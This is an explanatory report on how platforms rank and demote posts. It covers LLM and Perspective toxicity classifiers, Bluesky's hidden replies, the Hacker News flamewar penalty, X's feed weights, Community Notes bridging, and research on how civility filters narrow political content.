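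Which posts get flagged depends on both the model and the wording of the rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, using the same rules as Gemini, was wrong about more than two thirds of the random posts it flagged. When the researchers supplied only short definitions of each label, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number flagged. Two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, usually agreed, but Qwen often rated posts safe that Gemma called rude. Asked for reasons, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. Human moderators could disagree in the same way, but a platform that uses one model applies the same interpretation millions of times.

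Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, found larger differences among small models, using about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. The newer GPT-5.4 mini still flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 19% of the harmful ones. Repeating the runs with different random seeds hardly changed the error rates. The six general-purpose models that Hu studied most closely were also overconfident. If a site hid posts whenever one of these models reported 90% confidence, more than one in ten of those decisions would be wrong unless the site first corrected the confidence figures. Hu did this fairly well with a single adjustment per model.

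Written rules solve one of Perspective's problems, because the operator can see and change the definition. But according to Hartmann and colleagues, the rules can still change without notice, because companies track versions of their instructions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its model. An operator could change the position of thousands of posts overnight by editing one sentence about sarcasm, and users would have no way to find out.

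### Bluesky's hidden replies

Bluesky uses automatic judgements of this kind to rank replies. Its *Progress Update* (2025), published on 31 October, announced the model that decides which replies to hide. Replies that "cross the line" move down in threads, search results and notifications. The change to notifications matters most to the person under attack, who might otherwise get an alert for every insult. The announcement does not explain how the model works or where the line is.

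Besides toxicity, the model judges whether a reply is off-topic, which depends on the post above it, or in bad faith, which depends on the author's intentions. Bluesky's moderators apply the site's "rude" label entirely by hand, and did so 295,380 times in 2025, because the company considers rudeness a matter of context, intent and cultural norms. The reply model makes a similar judgement automatically. Bluesky can defend this by saying the penalty is mild, since anyone can still open the hidden replies with a click.

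The exemption for accounts that the reader follows probably prevents many of the errors described above, because friends who swear at each other mostly follow each other. It also makes a false positive matter less for a well-known author whom half the thread follows than for a newcomer with no followers, who loses nearly all their readers.

Some of the 79% fall in daily reports of anti-social behaviour may not be due to the new model. Late in 2025 the company replaced its 6 reporting categories with 39, so users may have filed some complaints under other categories. Reports of all kinds were also already falling during the year.

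The larger difficulty is that people can't report what they don't see. Suppose readers see replies from strangers 100,000 times a day and report one view in a thousand, which makes 100 reports. If the software hid replies at random until those views fell by 79%, about 21 reports would remain, which would match Bluesky's figure even though the software hadn't detected anything.

A biased model could reduce reports just as much. Bluesky notes that controversial posts often attract many reports from users who honestly disagree about whether they break the rules, and that some groups organize reporting campaigns against views they dislike. Suppose half of the 100 daily reports concern abuse and half concern polite but unpopular opinions. Software that hid only the unpopular opinions could cut reports by up to half without hiding any abuse. A drop in reports therefore doesn't show whether the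 software removed abuse or just opinions that annoyed people.

None of this suggests that Bluesky's model works badly. A good model would also have produced a large fall, and would probably have hidden a lot of real abuse. To test the model, Bluesky could ask people to judge a random sample of hidden and visible replies without telling them which were which. It could also switch the feature off for a randomly chosen group of users, then ask users with and without it what they thought of the conversations they read.

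## Detecting heated threads from comments, votes, blocks and reports

Heat signals, such as counts of comments, votes, blocks and reports, take very little computation and work in any language, and swearing between friends doesn't trigger them. But the same behaviour can mean different things. Hacker News treats a large number of comments as a sign of a fight, while X treats replies as a sign of interest.

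### The Hacker News formula

Ken Shirriff, a programmer, worked out most of the Hacker News system from outside. Every minute for several days in November 2013, he saved the top 60 stories and compared their order with a formula from code that the site's developers had published. Shirriff (2013), in *How Hacker News ranking really works*, gives it as:

score = (votes − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

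The exponent on age is larger than the exponent on votes, so even a very popular story eventually sinks. A story without penalties has a penalty factor of 1. Most stories ranked where the formula predicted, and the exceptions consistently ranked lower, so Shirriff could estimate their penalties. For example, a story about a trade agreement had a raw score of 1.649 but ranked between stories scoring 1.407 and 0.785, so its penalty factor was between 0.48 and 0.85.

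One penalty is meant to stop flamewars, long online arguments that interest few people besides the participants. *Inside the news.yc ranking formula*, an earlier post on the same blog, describes the published version. When a story has more than 20 comments and more comments than votes, the software multiplies its score by (votes/comments)². Having few comments doesn't raise a story's score. On the live site, Shirriff found that the penalty started at 40 comments and suspected, but couldn't prove, that the exponent was 3.

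A three-hour-old story with 101 votes scores 2.20, which is 100^0.8 (39.8) divided by 5^1.8 (18.1). If it has 150 comments, the squared penalty of (101/150)², or 0.45, lowers the score to about 1.00, the same as if each vote had counted for 0.37. The table shows how much the score depends on the exponent.

| Comments on a three-hour-old story with 101 votes | Score if the exponent is 2 | Score if the exponent is 3 |
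|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 150 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 0.56 | 0.28 |

On a front page that Shirriff recorded on 9 November, a story scoring 2.20 would have ranked second, one scoring 1.00 would have ranked third or fourth, and one scoring 0.28 would have dropped out of the top ten.

A story with 101 votes loses rank gradually, since its 102nd comment lowers its score by only about 2%. Less popular stories can drop all at once. A story with 20 votes and 39 comments has no penalty, but the 40th comment cuts its score to a quarter. Shirriff saw an article about Chromebook laptops fall from 5th place to 22nd at its 40th comment. A post offering to get people's health records from any doctor fell from 17th to below 60th. He advised readers not to comment on a story that already had more comments than votes, because they might sink it. People who dislike a story could use the same penalty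 to lower its rank by arguing in the comments, even politely.

The published code applies the controversy penalty to stories but not to the comments beneath them. A quarrel between two people can therefore push the whole story down the ranking, so everyone else in the discussion loses readers, while the quarrel keeps its place among the comments.

Shirriff estimated that about 20% of front-page stories and 38% of second-page stories carried a penalty. Those figures cover every kind of penalty, including automatic ones for certain websites, and he often couldn't tell whether moderators or users' flags had caused a drop. His own article lost 80% of its score minutes after it reached the front page, where it would otherwise have ranked fifth. He later heard that software for detecting organized voting had misfired.

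The site's FAQ still mentions the software for "overheated discussions" but gives no threshold or formula for it. Nobody outside the site can say how much of the 2013 system is still in use.

### Moderators and flags

Hacker News moderators can override the site's flamewar detection software. When a user asked about a post in 2020, the moderator dang replied that it had set off the detector. He said that moderators review affected submissions and turn the detector off for threads that aren't flamewars, as he had just done for this one.

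Moderators can lift a mistaken penalty, but they can't restore the time the story lost. Suppose they clear the story in the example two hours after the penalty is applied, and it has received no votes since because few people saw it. The story is now five hours old, so its score recovers only to 1.20 under the 2013 formula.

In January 2019, Hacker News demoted a post by the programmer James Fisher about his parents, who believe that the Earth is flat. The post had led the site for about an hour before dropping suddenly to 26th. Fisher, who ended up defending such demotions, tells the story in *How Hacker News stays interesting*. The moderators told him by email that one of them had put a penalty on the post, that the detector had then gone off, and that users had flagged it. The post had 211 comments and 173 points, so the squared penalty in the published code, if it still applied, would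 have cut the score by only about a third. That is rarely enough to move the top story to 26th, so the moderator's penalty and the flags probably caused most of the drop.

The email said the penalties were mainly about the discussion, not the article. Fisher agreed that the comments were bad. Some attacked him for writing about his family at all, and one commenter hoped their own children would "have the decency" not to do the same. A toxicity classifier could easily fail to flag a remark like that. Fisher called the demotion curation, not censorship, because the moderator had read the thread and explained the decision, and because anyone could see the post ranked among much older ones. But he got the explanation only because he wrote in to ask.

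Users can flag a story as unsuitable. In January 2026, after users suspected political motives behind the flags on one story, dang checked every account that had flagged it. About half a dozen, a small fraction of the total, seemed to be flagging for purely political reasons. Nearly all of the accounts were well established, so he wasn't too worried about fake ones. He said flags on political stories come from "a coalition" of people who want less politics on the site and people who dislike the politics of a particular story. Users who flag only political stories, and always in the same direction, usually lose the right to flag.

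To support this, dang listed dozens of other stories that the remaining accounts had flagged. They include an introduction to database indexes, a complaint about dark mode and a review of a small computer, alongside news such as the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk. The list makes it plausible that most of these users want a quieter site, but it doesn't show why they flagged this story, which loses rank whatever their reason. Someone who flags dull tutorials can also flag stories that embarrass their own party, and would keep the right to do so, because dang's test only catches accounts that flag nothing except politics. One user thanked him for the examples and said that in the end they had to trust him.

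### Blocks, mutes and reports on X

X's main feed handles conflict by predicting how a reader will respond to each post. When X published the feed's code on 20 January 2026, the model estimated how likely a reader was to take each of fifteen actions (PPC Land, 2026). Eleven suggest interest, such as liking, replying or following the author. The other four are clicking "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The model now makes about sixty predictions, but these four still carry the large negative weights.

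The table's August weights come from Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian article on that month's release, and its December weights come from Mick. The last column uses the August weights to show the estimated chance of each action that would cancel the benefit of a 5% chance of a reply.

| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 | Weight in December 2026 | Chance that cancels a 5% chance of a reply |
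|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | −43.2 | −55.72 | 0.58% |
| Block | −31.2 | −31.2 | 0.80% |
| Mute | −58.8 | −58.8 | 0.43% |
| Report | −234 | −234 | 0.11% |

A block lowers a post's score less than a mute does, which looks odd because blocking is more drastic. Part of the reason may be that the weights also compensate for how rare an action is. According to Antipov, X explained in August that the estimated chance of a report is on average less than a thousandth that of a like. With a like weighted at 0.5, reports on average subtract less than half of what likes add, so only a post with an unusually high chance of being reported loses much.

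The weight of a like has also risen since August, from 0.5 to 0.708. All four penalties, including the one for "not interested", were therefore smaller relative to a like in December than in August.

A post's total score can still be negative. Suppose the model gives one reader a 6% chance of liking a post, a 5% chance of replying and a 0.2% chance of reporting it. The total is 0.03 + 0.25 − 0.468, or about −0.19. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that X then squeezes the score into a narrow band just above zero. This ranks the post below everything with a positive total, so that reader will almost certainly not see it. The trade site Social Media Today tells brands that divisive posts still work on X but have become risky.

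A penalized story on Hacker News sinks for everyone, but a post on X that sinks for one reader may stay near the top for another. According to the comments in X's code that Antipov summarizes, a block or report mostly affects recommendations to people who behave like the user who made it. If gun owners keep reporting posts in favour of a gun ban, those posts should fade mainly from the feeds of other gun owners. This makes it harder for a hostile crowd to bury a view completely, but the readers who stop seeing it will often be the ones who disagree with it.

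When ranking posts, X also ignores a negative action unless the person saw the post in their home feed. A group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should therefore have little effect on its rank. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that organized reports could still influence moderation or the model's later training. A campaign might also hurt the author even if it doesn't lower the post's rank, since X counts blocks and mutes when it ranks accounts.

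Mick found another heat signal in December's code, though X had not switched it on. It would take 70% off the score of a stranger's post that gets more than 7 reposts per 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual. A post with 1,000 likes and 70 reposts would keep its full score, and one more repost would leave it with 30%. X calls this measure "negativity". Angry posts may well fit the pattern, but so might flood warnings or appeals for missing children, because people repost these without much wanting to like them.

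There is a good case for negative signals. The 2023 essay on Twitter's code for the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed their high weight, because readers can improve their own feeds by spending a little time showing the system what they don't want. It described clearer controls as preferable, but this as better than nothing. Threads, Meta's rival to X, also uses negative signals. Meta's *Instagram Threads Feed AI system* tells users that hiding a post also helps to limit similar posts in their feed.

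### What X's releases leave out

Researchers were mostly critical of the January release. X said it had left out the weights for security reasons, although Twitter had published weights in 2023. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, complained that the code gave the false impression that outsiders could use it to audit the feed. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social networks, had "the code to run the algorithm" but not the model it needs. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon wanted the training data, since a model that learns from biased data may be biased regardless of the rest of the code.

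The weights were still missing on 15 May, when X published an update that the newsletter helloai examined in detail. X added them on 13 August, along with the code that trains and runs the model, some synthetic data and small versions of the model for outsiders to experiment with. This answers the complaint about the weights but doesn't answer Lazzaroni or Foroughifar, because X has not released the trained model or the data behind it.

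The published code shows that X multiplies the predicted chance of a report by −234, but outsiders can't check which posts the model rates as likely to be reported. This matters most for contested topics. Suppose the model gives a typical post against abortion a 0.05% chance of being reported and a typical post in favour a 0.10% chance, or the other way round. With a weight that large, the difference could decide which side a neutral reader sees first, and the published code would not reveal it.

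Gregor Wiedemann, a social scientist in Hamburg, made a similar point in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, which appeared in January. Earlier versions of the code openly contained measures for Elon Musk's posts and for Republican and Democratic ones. Now, he argued, any such preference sits in the trained model, which has learned to show posts that draw reactions. He said this favours right-wing and populist accounts, because insults and outrage draw reactions quickly. That is an inference from how the model learns, and testing it would require access to the model or a study of what users see.

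It is also unclear whether X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026, Musk promised to invite third parties to check, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Until someone does and reports the result, outsiders have to guess at some points. For instance, Mick found that X now labels posts that fish for replies, and that a label may cancel the points a post would get for those replies. The public code doesn't include the final switch for this, so Mick can't confirm his guess that it is on.

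### Quarrels, lively threads and unpopular opinions

A post by a Hacker News user, *Tell HN*, explains why a high ratio of comments to votes suggests a flamewar. The same few people keep replying to each other, but each can vote only once, and nobody else cares enough to vote. The ratio fails when many people have something to say about a story that they find only mildly interesting. The post's example is a thread about bathrooms in houses, which had more than 200 comments and fewer than 100 votes. The 2013 formula would have cut its score by more than three quarters.

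In that thread, 144 people had commented, so most can't have written much more than once. One user suggested comparing the number of commenters with the number of comments, since people in a flamewar comment repeatedly. The author answered that this would take more computing and might not help enough to be worth it. This check would probably have spared the bathroom thread, but it would also have missed a pile-on, in which hundreds of people each insult somebody once.

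X makes the opposite mistake when it treats an angry reply as a sign of interest. A study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences followed 715 American users who answered a questionnaire about their values and let a browser extension record their feeds. According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, X's ranking was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with the reader's own values. Ziv Epstein, a co-author, told 404 Media (2026) that X weights some types of engagement more than others. Replies make up less than 7% of interactions, but they are weighted so heavily that people who keep arguing with posts they hate will see more of them.

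Nikita Bier, until recently X's head of product, said in August that the finding was out of date. He agreed that the reply estimate had been the largest cause, but said X had since boosted its weight heavily for friends' posts, which had sharply reduced such material. The published code raises the weight of a reply from 5 to 20 for original posts when the author and reader follow each other. This helps friends' posts outrank strangers' provocations, but an expected angry reply to a stranger still has a weight of 5. Bier gave no data, and Engadget's reporter hadn't noticed any improvement.

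Blocks, mutes and reports are less likely to be mistaken for interest, but like the reports on Bluesky, they don't distinguish dislike of abuse from dislike of the opinion or the speaker. A woman may block a man for sending her threats, and a politician's fan may block a reporter for asking an awkward question, but both are recorded as blocks. "Not interested" is vaguer still, and could mean boredom, disgust or disagreement.

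Counting reports without considering who sent them can make a polite minority look abusive. Suppose 10,000 people see an abusive post and 20 report it for the abuse. Another 10,000 see a courteous post by a member of an unpopular religion, and 20 report it because they can't stand the religion. If the model learns that both kinds of post have a 0.2% chance of being reported, X's formula takes 0.468 points from each, enough to keep most posts from ranking well. A report from someone who usually likes an author's posts is better evidence of abuse than one from a committed opponent, yet the formula gives both the same weight.

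## Ranking by constructiveness and by agreement across groups

A site can look for comments worth promoting instead of relying on complaints. This also lets it distinguish a careful argument from "Nice article!", even though both get similar toxicity scores because neither is rude.

### Rewarding reasoning and curiosity

Jigsaw added experimental "bridging" attributes to Perspective. These score a comment for qualities that may help people understand each other. *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024) defines several of them. A comment shows reasoning if it makes specific or well-argued points without disrespect or provocation. It shows curiosity if it asks questions to understand a person or subject better, and compassion if it shows concern for other people's feelings. An operator can combine the scores. For example, one ranker in *The Prosocial Ranking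 Challenge* (2026) gives six attributes equal weight.

Jigsaw trained these classifiers much like the toxicity model. Given one comment that shows curiosity and one that doesn't, the curiosity classifier scores the first higher about 87% of the time. But people often disagree about which comments have these qualities. In a pilot by Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, agreement among crowd workers ranged from 0.09 to 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With better definitions, it still ranged only from 0.12 to 0.43. The team then hired American raters who discussed hard cases at weekly meetings, and agreement improved.

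In *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect*, Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024), who worked at Jigsaw, tested how such a ranking affects readers. They showed 460 American news readers ten of the 1,317 comments on a New York Times opinion piece about politics, and ten comments on a list of restaurants. One group saw the comments the newspaper's site displayed first. The others saw the top ten for constructiveness (Jigsaw's earlier name for reasoning), curiosity or personal stories. The table gives the average ratings for the politics piece.

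| Question about the politics comments | Site's order | Curiosity | Constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a newcomer get hostile replies? (1 to 5) | 4.53 | 4.16 | 4.14 |
| Would others treat you with respect? (1 to 4) | 1.75 | 2.07 | 2.04 |
| Are the comments informative? (1 to 4) | 2.13 | 2.65 | 2.69 |
| Are they trustworthy? (1 to 4) | 1.89 | 2.33 | 2.35 |
| Are they interesting? (1 to 4) | 2.21 | 2.59 | 2.63 |

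All these differences from the site's order were statistically significant except the difference in respect when comments were ranked by constructiveness. Informativeness rose by about half a standard deviation, which is a lot for a change that only reorders comments. Still, readers of the best version thought a newcomer would probably get hostile replies, and no version made people more likely to return. Personal stories did not improve the comments on the politics piece, where some readers saw them as biased, but they made the restaurant comments more informative.

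The experiment covered two articles, left out replies and votes, and asked people for their impressions but didn't observe their behavior. It also didn't examine which arguments fell out of the top ten. There is some reason to worry about those arguments, because the definition of constructiveness excludes disrespect. The former incinerator employee's comment makes a very specific point, but would probably score badly because of the swearing.

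### What editors and voters prefer

The people who run a forum may disagree with its users about what makes a good comment. *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (Böwing and Gildersleve, 2024) compares the two groups' preferences using 1.2 million comments under 5,874 articles in the Austrian newspaper Der Standard. Editors and community staff pin about 0.5% of comments to the top, and any registered reader can vote comments up or down.

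For each discussion with pinned comments, the researchers compared those comments with an equal number of the most upvoted ones. At Der Standard, an average of 59.5% of the comments on either list were on both, while an earlier study of The New York Times found only 17.2%. The overlap at Der Standard may be inflated because pinned comments get more readers and therefore more votes.

Editors liked long comments with a varied vocabulary. With other measured features equal, a comment one standard deviation above average in vocabulary variety had 73% higher odds of being pinned. Readers tended to prefer shorter, simpler comments that stayed on the article's subject, and authors with many followers. Both groups slightly preferred positive comments to negative ones, so they differed more over style than over heat. If a constructiveness score resembles the editors' taste, it will favour people who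 already write like editors. Sanders made the same complaint about deliberation.

Böwing and Gildersleve also re-sorted the old discussions under 66 combinations of rules. They scored how well each rule brought comments with a given quality into the first ten, from −1 for the worst possible order through 0 for a random one to 1 for the best. Pinning the editors' choices raised the score for varied vocabulary by about 0.10. Sorting by a model's prediction of upvotes raised it by 0.42, because elaborate comments get more upvotes (and more downvotes). It also made the first ten somewhat more negative. Whoever chooses the sorting rule therefore has more influence on what readers see than an editor who pins a few comments. No readers saw the re-sorted threads.

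### How Community Notes looks for agreement

Votes also have the weakness of favouring the side with more voters on contested topics. Bridging-based ranking instead favours posts approved by people who usually disagree. Its best-documented use is X's Community Notes, formerly Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes that add context to possibly misleading posts, and others rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Software then decides which notes the public sees. At first, a note needed a large majority of raters in its favour. On 28 February 2022, X replaced this rule with the method described in *Birdwatch* (2022).

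The software turns the ratings into 1, 0.5 and 0 and tries to reproduce them all with one formula:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The model receives no information about anyone's politics. It finds the values that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings, with a penalty on large values. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes the viewpoints as points on a line, with one camp on each side of zero. The last term raises the predicted rating when a rater and a note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

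Only a note's helpfulness score determines whether it is displayed. A note that scores 0.40 or more appears under the post, and the software marks a note that scores −0.08 or less as not helpful. Notes in between need more ratings, and only contributors can see them in the meantime, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026). According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), the software penalizes large values five times more heavily for helpfulness and leniency than for viewpoints, so when shared opinions could explain a high rating, the viewpoint term accounts for much of it rather than helpfulness.

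Suppose the incinerator's owner posts that the plant always obeys the law, and 100 people rate two notes about the post. One note says, correctly, that the plant's own records show 14 illegal emissions last year. The other says that a national agency sets the limits. Eighty raters oppose the incinerator and twenty support it. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example sets the opponents' viewpoint at 1, the supporters' at −1 and the overall average at 0.40, and ignores leniency and the penalties.

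| Note | Opponents who find it helpful | Supporters who find it helpful | All raters | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 illegal emissions | 100% | 20% | 84% | 0.40 | 0.20 | Hidden |
| Agency sets the limits | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0 | 0.45 | Shown |

For the first note, the formula must give 1 for opponents and 0.20 for supporters. This requires a helpfulness of 0.20 and a viewpoint of 0.40, since 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.40 = 1 and 0.40 + 0.20 − 0.40 = 0.20. The two notes have almost the same overall approval, and a majority rule with a cut-off of 84% would have shown both. Under the bridging method, readers see the note on who sets the limits but not the note that the plant broke them.

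The same arithmetic would also hide a false note accusing the owner of bribery if the camps split over it in the same way. The method is designed to do this, so that eighty people can't push a smear past the other twenty. But the software uses only ratings, so it can't distinguish a divisive truth from a divisive smear when both get the same ratings.

Another limit is that X places viewpoints on a single line. *Two Fault Lines* reports that X does this to avoid overfitting (mistaking noise in the ratings for a pattern) and expects to add dimensions as data accumulate. If the line mostly separates left from right, a note that both sides accept will count as bridging even if it divides landlords from tenants.

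Outsiders can at least check the method. *Request a Note* (2025) reran X's published algorithm and got the same status as X for 99.7% of notes. Nobody can run the same check on X's main feed.

### Notes that never appear

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that only about 13% of posts that have received a note display one. It attributes this to a shortage of ratings, so raters did not necessarily disagree about a hidden note. Displayed notes appear on average 26 hours after the post, but half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of notes rated helpful had been falling since May 2024, and suggests that note writers may give up when most of their notes never appear.

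Notes on divisive subjects seem less likely to be rated helpful. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review, cites work by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti showing that the more polarizing the subject, the less likely accurate notes are to reach helpful status. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the months after October 2022, the first note was eventually rated helpful on 12.6% of noted posts about controversial subjects, such as national politics and public health, compared with 19.9% of noted posts about other subjects.

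Before October the two figures were 6.1% and 6.2%, though the bridging method had been running since the spring. The second figure is rough, but the similarity suggests bridging alone didn't create the gap. In September 2022, X had begun scoring contributors on whether their ratings matched a note's final status, and newcomers needed a minimum score to write notes. This gives people a reason to guess the outcome instead of reporting what they think, especially on subjects where they expect to lose. Among 1,202 contributors active before and after the change, the correlation between ratings and the match of viewpoints fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

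Alimohammadi and colleagues present the comparison as descriptive, and X relaxed its definition of helpfulness at about the same time. If they are right about the cause, the scoring rule undermines the method, because approval from the other camp is informative only if its members feel free to withhold it. They propose judging contributors by how predictable their ratings are, given their viewpoint, so that someone who consistently dissents keeps full influence.

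Ranking by cross-group approval can leave people unrepresented in comment sections too. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli et al., 2025) used comments from two online consultation sessions on campus protests, each with about 300 participants. For each of ten questions, it compared the top eight comments chosen by several rules. One rule scored a comment by its lowest approval rate among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants, so approval of 90%, 80% and 30% gave a score of 30%. On average, 15% of participants approved of none of the eight comments this rule chose, only slightly fewer than the 18% left out when comments were ranked by popularity alone. Ranking by Jigsaw's seven bridging attributes, which are scored from the text alone, left out 4%.

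The researchers then required the list to represent any group of about 38 or more of the 300 people who all approved of the same comment. A group that size is big enough to deserve one of the eight places. This requirement cut the 15% to 4% and lowered the cross-group score by only about 6%. Nobody saw these lists either, and software had inferred most of the approvals from a few votes per person. The software may have predicted too much approval for long comments, which would make Jigsaw's attributes look better than they are.

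### Disagreement without hostility

Another approach is to measure disagreement and hostility separately. *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts* (Seckin, Truong and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1.44 million posts from 50 Reddit forums. One model, trained on ratings of 3,556 Wikipedia topics, estimates how likely people are to argue about a post. The other predicts the average toxicity of the comments a post will receive.

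About 8% of the posts were toxic, but 53% drew at least one toxic comment. Only 6% were toxic and also drew toxic comments, so a filter on the posts themselves would have missed almost nine in ten of those that drew toxic comments. A post's controversy correlated more strongly with the toxicity of its replies (0.48) than the post's own toxicity did (0.26). Even so, controversy and toxic replies often did not go together. Posts on student loan forgiveness, healthcare, climate change and artificial intelligence were often controversial but drew fairly civil replies, while posts on abortion, race and the January 6 riot drew toxic ones. Wording also mattered within a topic. A post accusing Kamala Harris of supporting the killing of unborn children ranked in the 99th percentile for toxic replies, while one asking whether 15 weeks would be a reasonable limit on abortion ranked in the 39th.

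Seckin and colleagues warn that ranking for low toxicity alone may favour neutral posts over controversial ones that attract a range of views. They suggest favouring controversial posts that are likely to get civil replies, but they haven't tested this on a live feed. Controversial posts with more "name-calling" tended to get more toxic replies, but the study measured name-calling as the share of proper nouns, so "Mayor Kovacs signed the permit" would count. A ranking trained on such patterns might demote posts for saying who was responsible. Any author could also lose readers because of how strangers were expected to reply.

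In response to worries that bridging systems bury disagreement, their designers say they want to change how people conduct conflict, not remove it. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues distinguish constructive conflict, marked by reasoning, curiosity and respect, from destructive conflict, marked by moral outrage and by language that treats opponents as inferior. This distinction isn't neutral about anger, since their examples of moral outrage include "Plagiarism sickens me because its motive is vanity", which Srinivasan could well call apt.

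Community Notes offers some evidence for the reply. Bertani and colleagues compared contributors before and after the switch to bridging. The share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%, but contributors split less cleanly into two opposing groups, and a score measuring this split fell from 0.74 to 0.65. The researchers suggest that the switch may have changed the form of conflict without eliminating it, though they can't rule out the effects of other changes on the platform. They also suggest that contributors may have rated notes as unhelpful to earn points easily, but this can explain little of the rise because X introduced the points in September 2022, the last month of their data.

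The reply is more convincing for Jigsaw's attributes than for cross-group approval. A calm, well-sourced comment arguing that the incinerator should close tomorrow can score highly for reasoning no matter how many people reject its conclusion. Under a rule that requires approval from both camps, the same comment will rank low unless some of the incinerator's supporters approve of it.

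## Which topics lose visibility

A filter that scores only tone can still remove a larger share of the content on some subjects than on others. Mahyar Habibi, Dirk Hovy and Carlo Schwarz measured this effect for American politics in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (revised March 2026).

### Deleting toxic tweets from a sample

The researchers began with a random sample of American Twitter accounts, about 430,000 of which were still active in early 2022. They drew 5 million political tweets from everything those accounts had posted since 2014. They scored each tweet's toxicity with Perspective, removed the tweets above a threshold, and compared the rest with the full set.

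*Ranking for Civility* uses text embeddings to compare the meanings of tweets. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces for a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "The council raised bus fares" and "Bus tickets cost more after last night's vote" should have similar embeddings, while a soup recipe should have a very different one. The model in this study gives every tweet 768 numbers, so the 5 million tweets form a cloud of points in a space with 768 dimensions.

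Deleting tweets can shift the centre of the cloud, if the remaining tweets are on average about something else, or shrink the cloud, if they are more alike. The Bhattacharyya distance combines both effects in one number. It is the negative logarithm of the overlap between two clouds, so identical clouds have a distance of 0. For clouds with a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, the formula is:

distance = ⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln[det Σ / √(det Σ₁ × det Σ₂)]

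Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average embeddings before and after the deletion. The matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ record how much the 768 numbers vary, separately and together, and Σ is the average of the two. The determinant, det, condenses a matrix into one figure for the size of the cloud. The first term measures the shift of the centre and the second measures the change in spread. (The formula in the paper lacks the logarithm, without which two identical clouds would be 0.5 apart.)

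Suppose, for simplicity, that each tweet is represented by one number, and that these numbers have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If a filter moves the average to 0.2 without changing the variance, the distance is 0.2²/8, or 0.005. If it halves the variance without changing the average, the distance is ½ ln(0.75/√0.5), or about 0.03.

With a toxicity threshold of 0.8, the researchers deleted 3% of the tweets and got a distance of about 0.07, or an overlap of 93%. (The paper's text gives 0.7, but its charts show about 0.07.) Deleting the same number of tweets at random left the distance at practically zero. The results were similar with other embedding models, other companies' toxicity scores, and German and Italian tweets.

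For comparison, the researchers used software to sort the tweets into 67 topics and then deleted a few topics at random. They had to delete four topics, which held 6% of the tweets, to reach a distance of about 0.07. Per tweet deleted, deleting by toxicity changed the content about twice as much as deleting random topics.

The effect on any single topic was smaller than the comparison suggests. No topic disappeared, and the worst-hit one lost only about a tenth of its tweets. When the researchers instead deleted the same number of tweets from the outer edge of the cloud, the distance was about five times as large. The average similarity between pairs of tweets, another common measure, hardly changed at any threshold. The researchers point out that an average over so many unchanged tweets can't reflect the loss of a few. That is true, but the small change also suggests that someone who read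 a handful of tweets before and after would be unlikely to notice a difference.

About 96% of the shift came from the cloud of tweet embeddings shrinking. The average political tweet stayed much the same, but the tweets around it varied less. The researchers conclude that the filter tends to remove positions that people express less often. This is plausible, but embeddings also reflect style, so a tweet can be far from the centre because of unusual wording rather than a rare opinion.

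The topic that lost the most visibility was a cluster of insults, with words such as "idiot" and "moron". Racism and Trump came next, and the twenty most affected topics also included Black Lives Matter, the police, protests and prisons. The results barely changed when the researchers left out the insults cluster. Abortion, guns, immigration, taxes and health care were not among the twenty, so the filter mostly affected talk about politicians, parties and race, and had less effect on arguments about policy. Seckin and colleagues found that posts about abortion draw especially toxic replies on Reddit. A filter based on expected replies would therefore demote many abortion posts that a filter scoring each post by its own words would spare.

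The racism cluster combines racist tweets with tweets complaining about racism, and the study doesn't report how many of each the filter removed.

### Lost words and lost subjects

The cloud might have shrunk only because swear words had gone. To check, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrite every tweet that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, telling it to change as little as possible. The tweets' average toxicity fell from 0.71 to 0.26. Replacing the toxic tweets with the rewrites shifted the content less than deleting them did. The two methods should have had the same effect if only toxic language had been lost, so part of the loss must have been in the tweets' subject matter.

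A second test led to the same conclusion. The researchers worked out how the embeddings of toxic tweets differ from those of their polite versions and removed that difference from all the embeddings. Deleting the toxic tweets again caused a somewhat smaller but still substantial shift.

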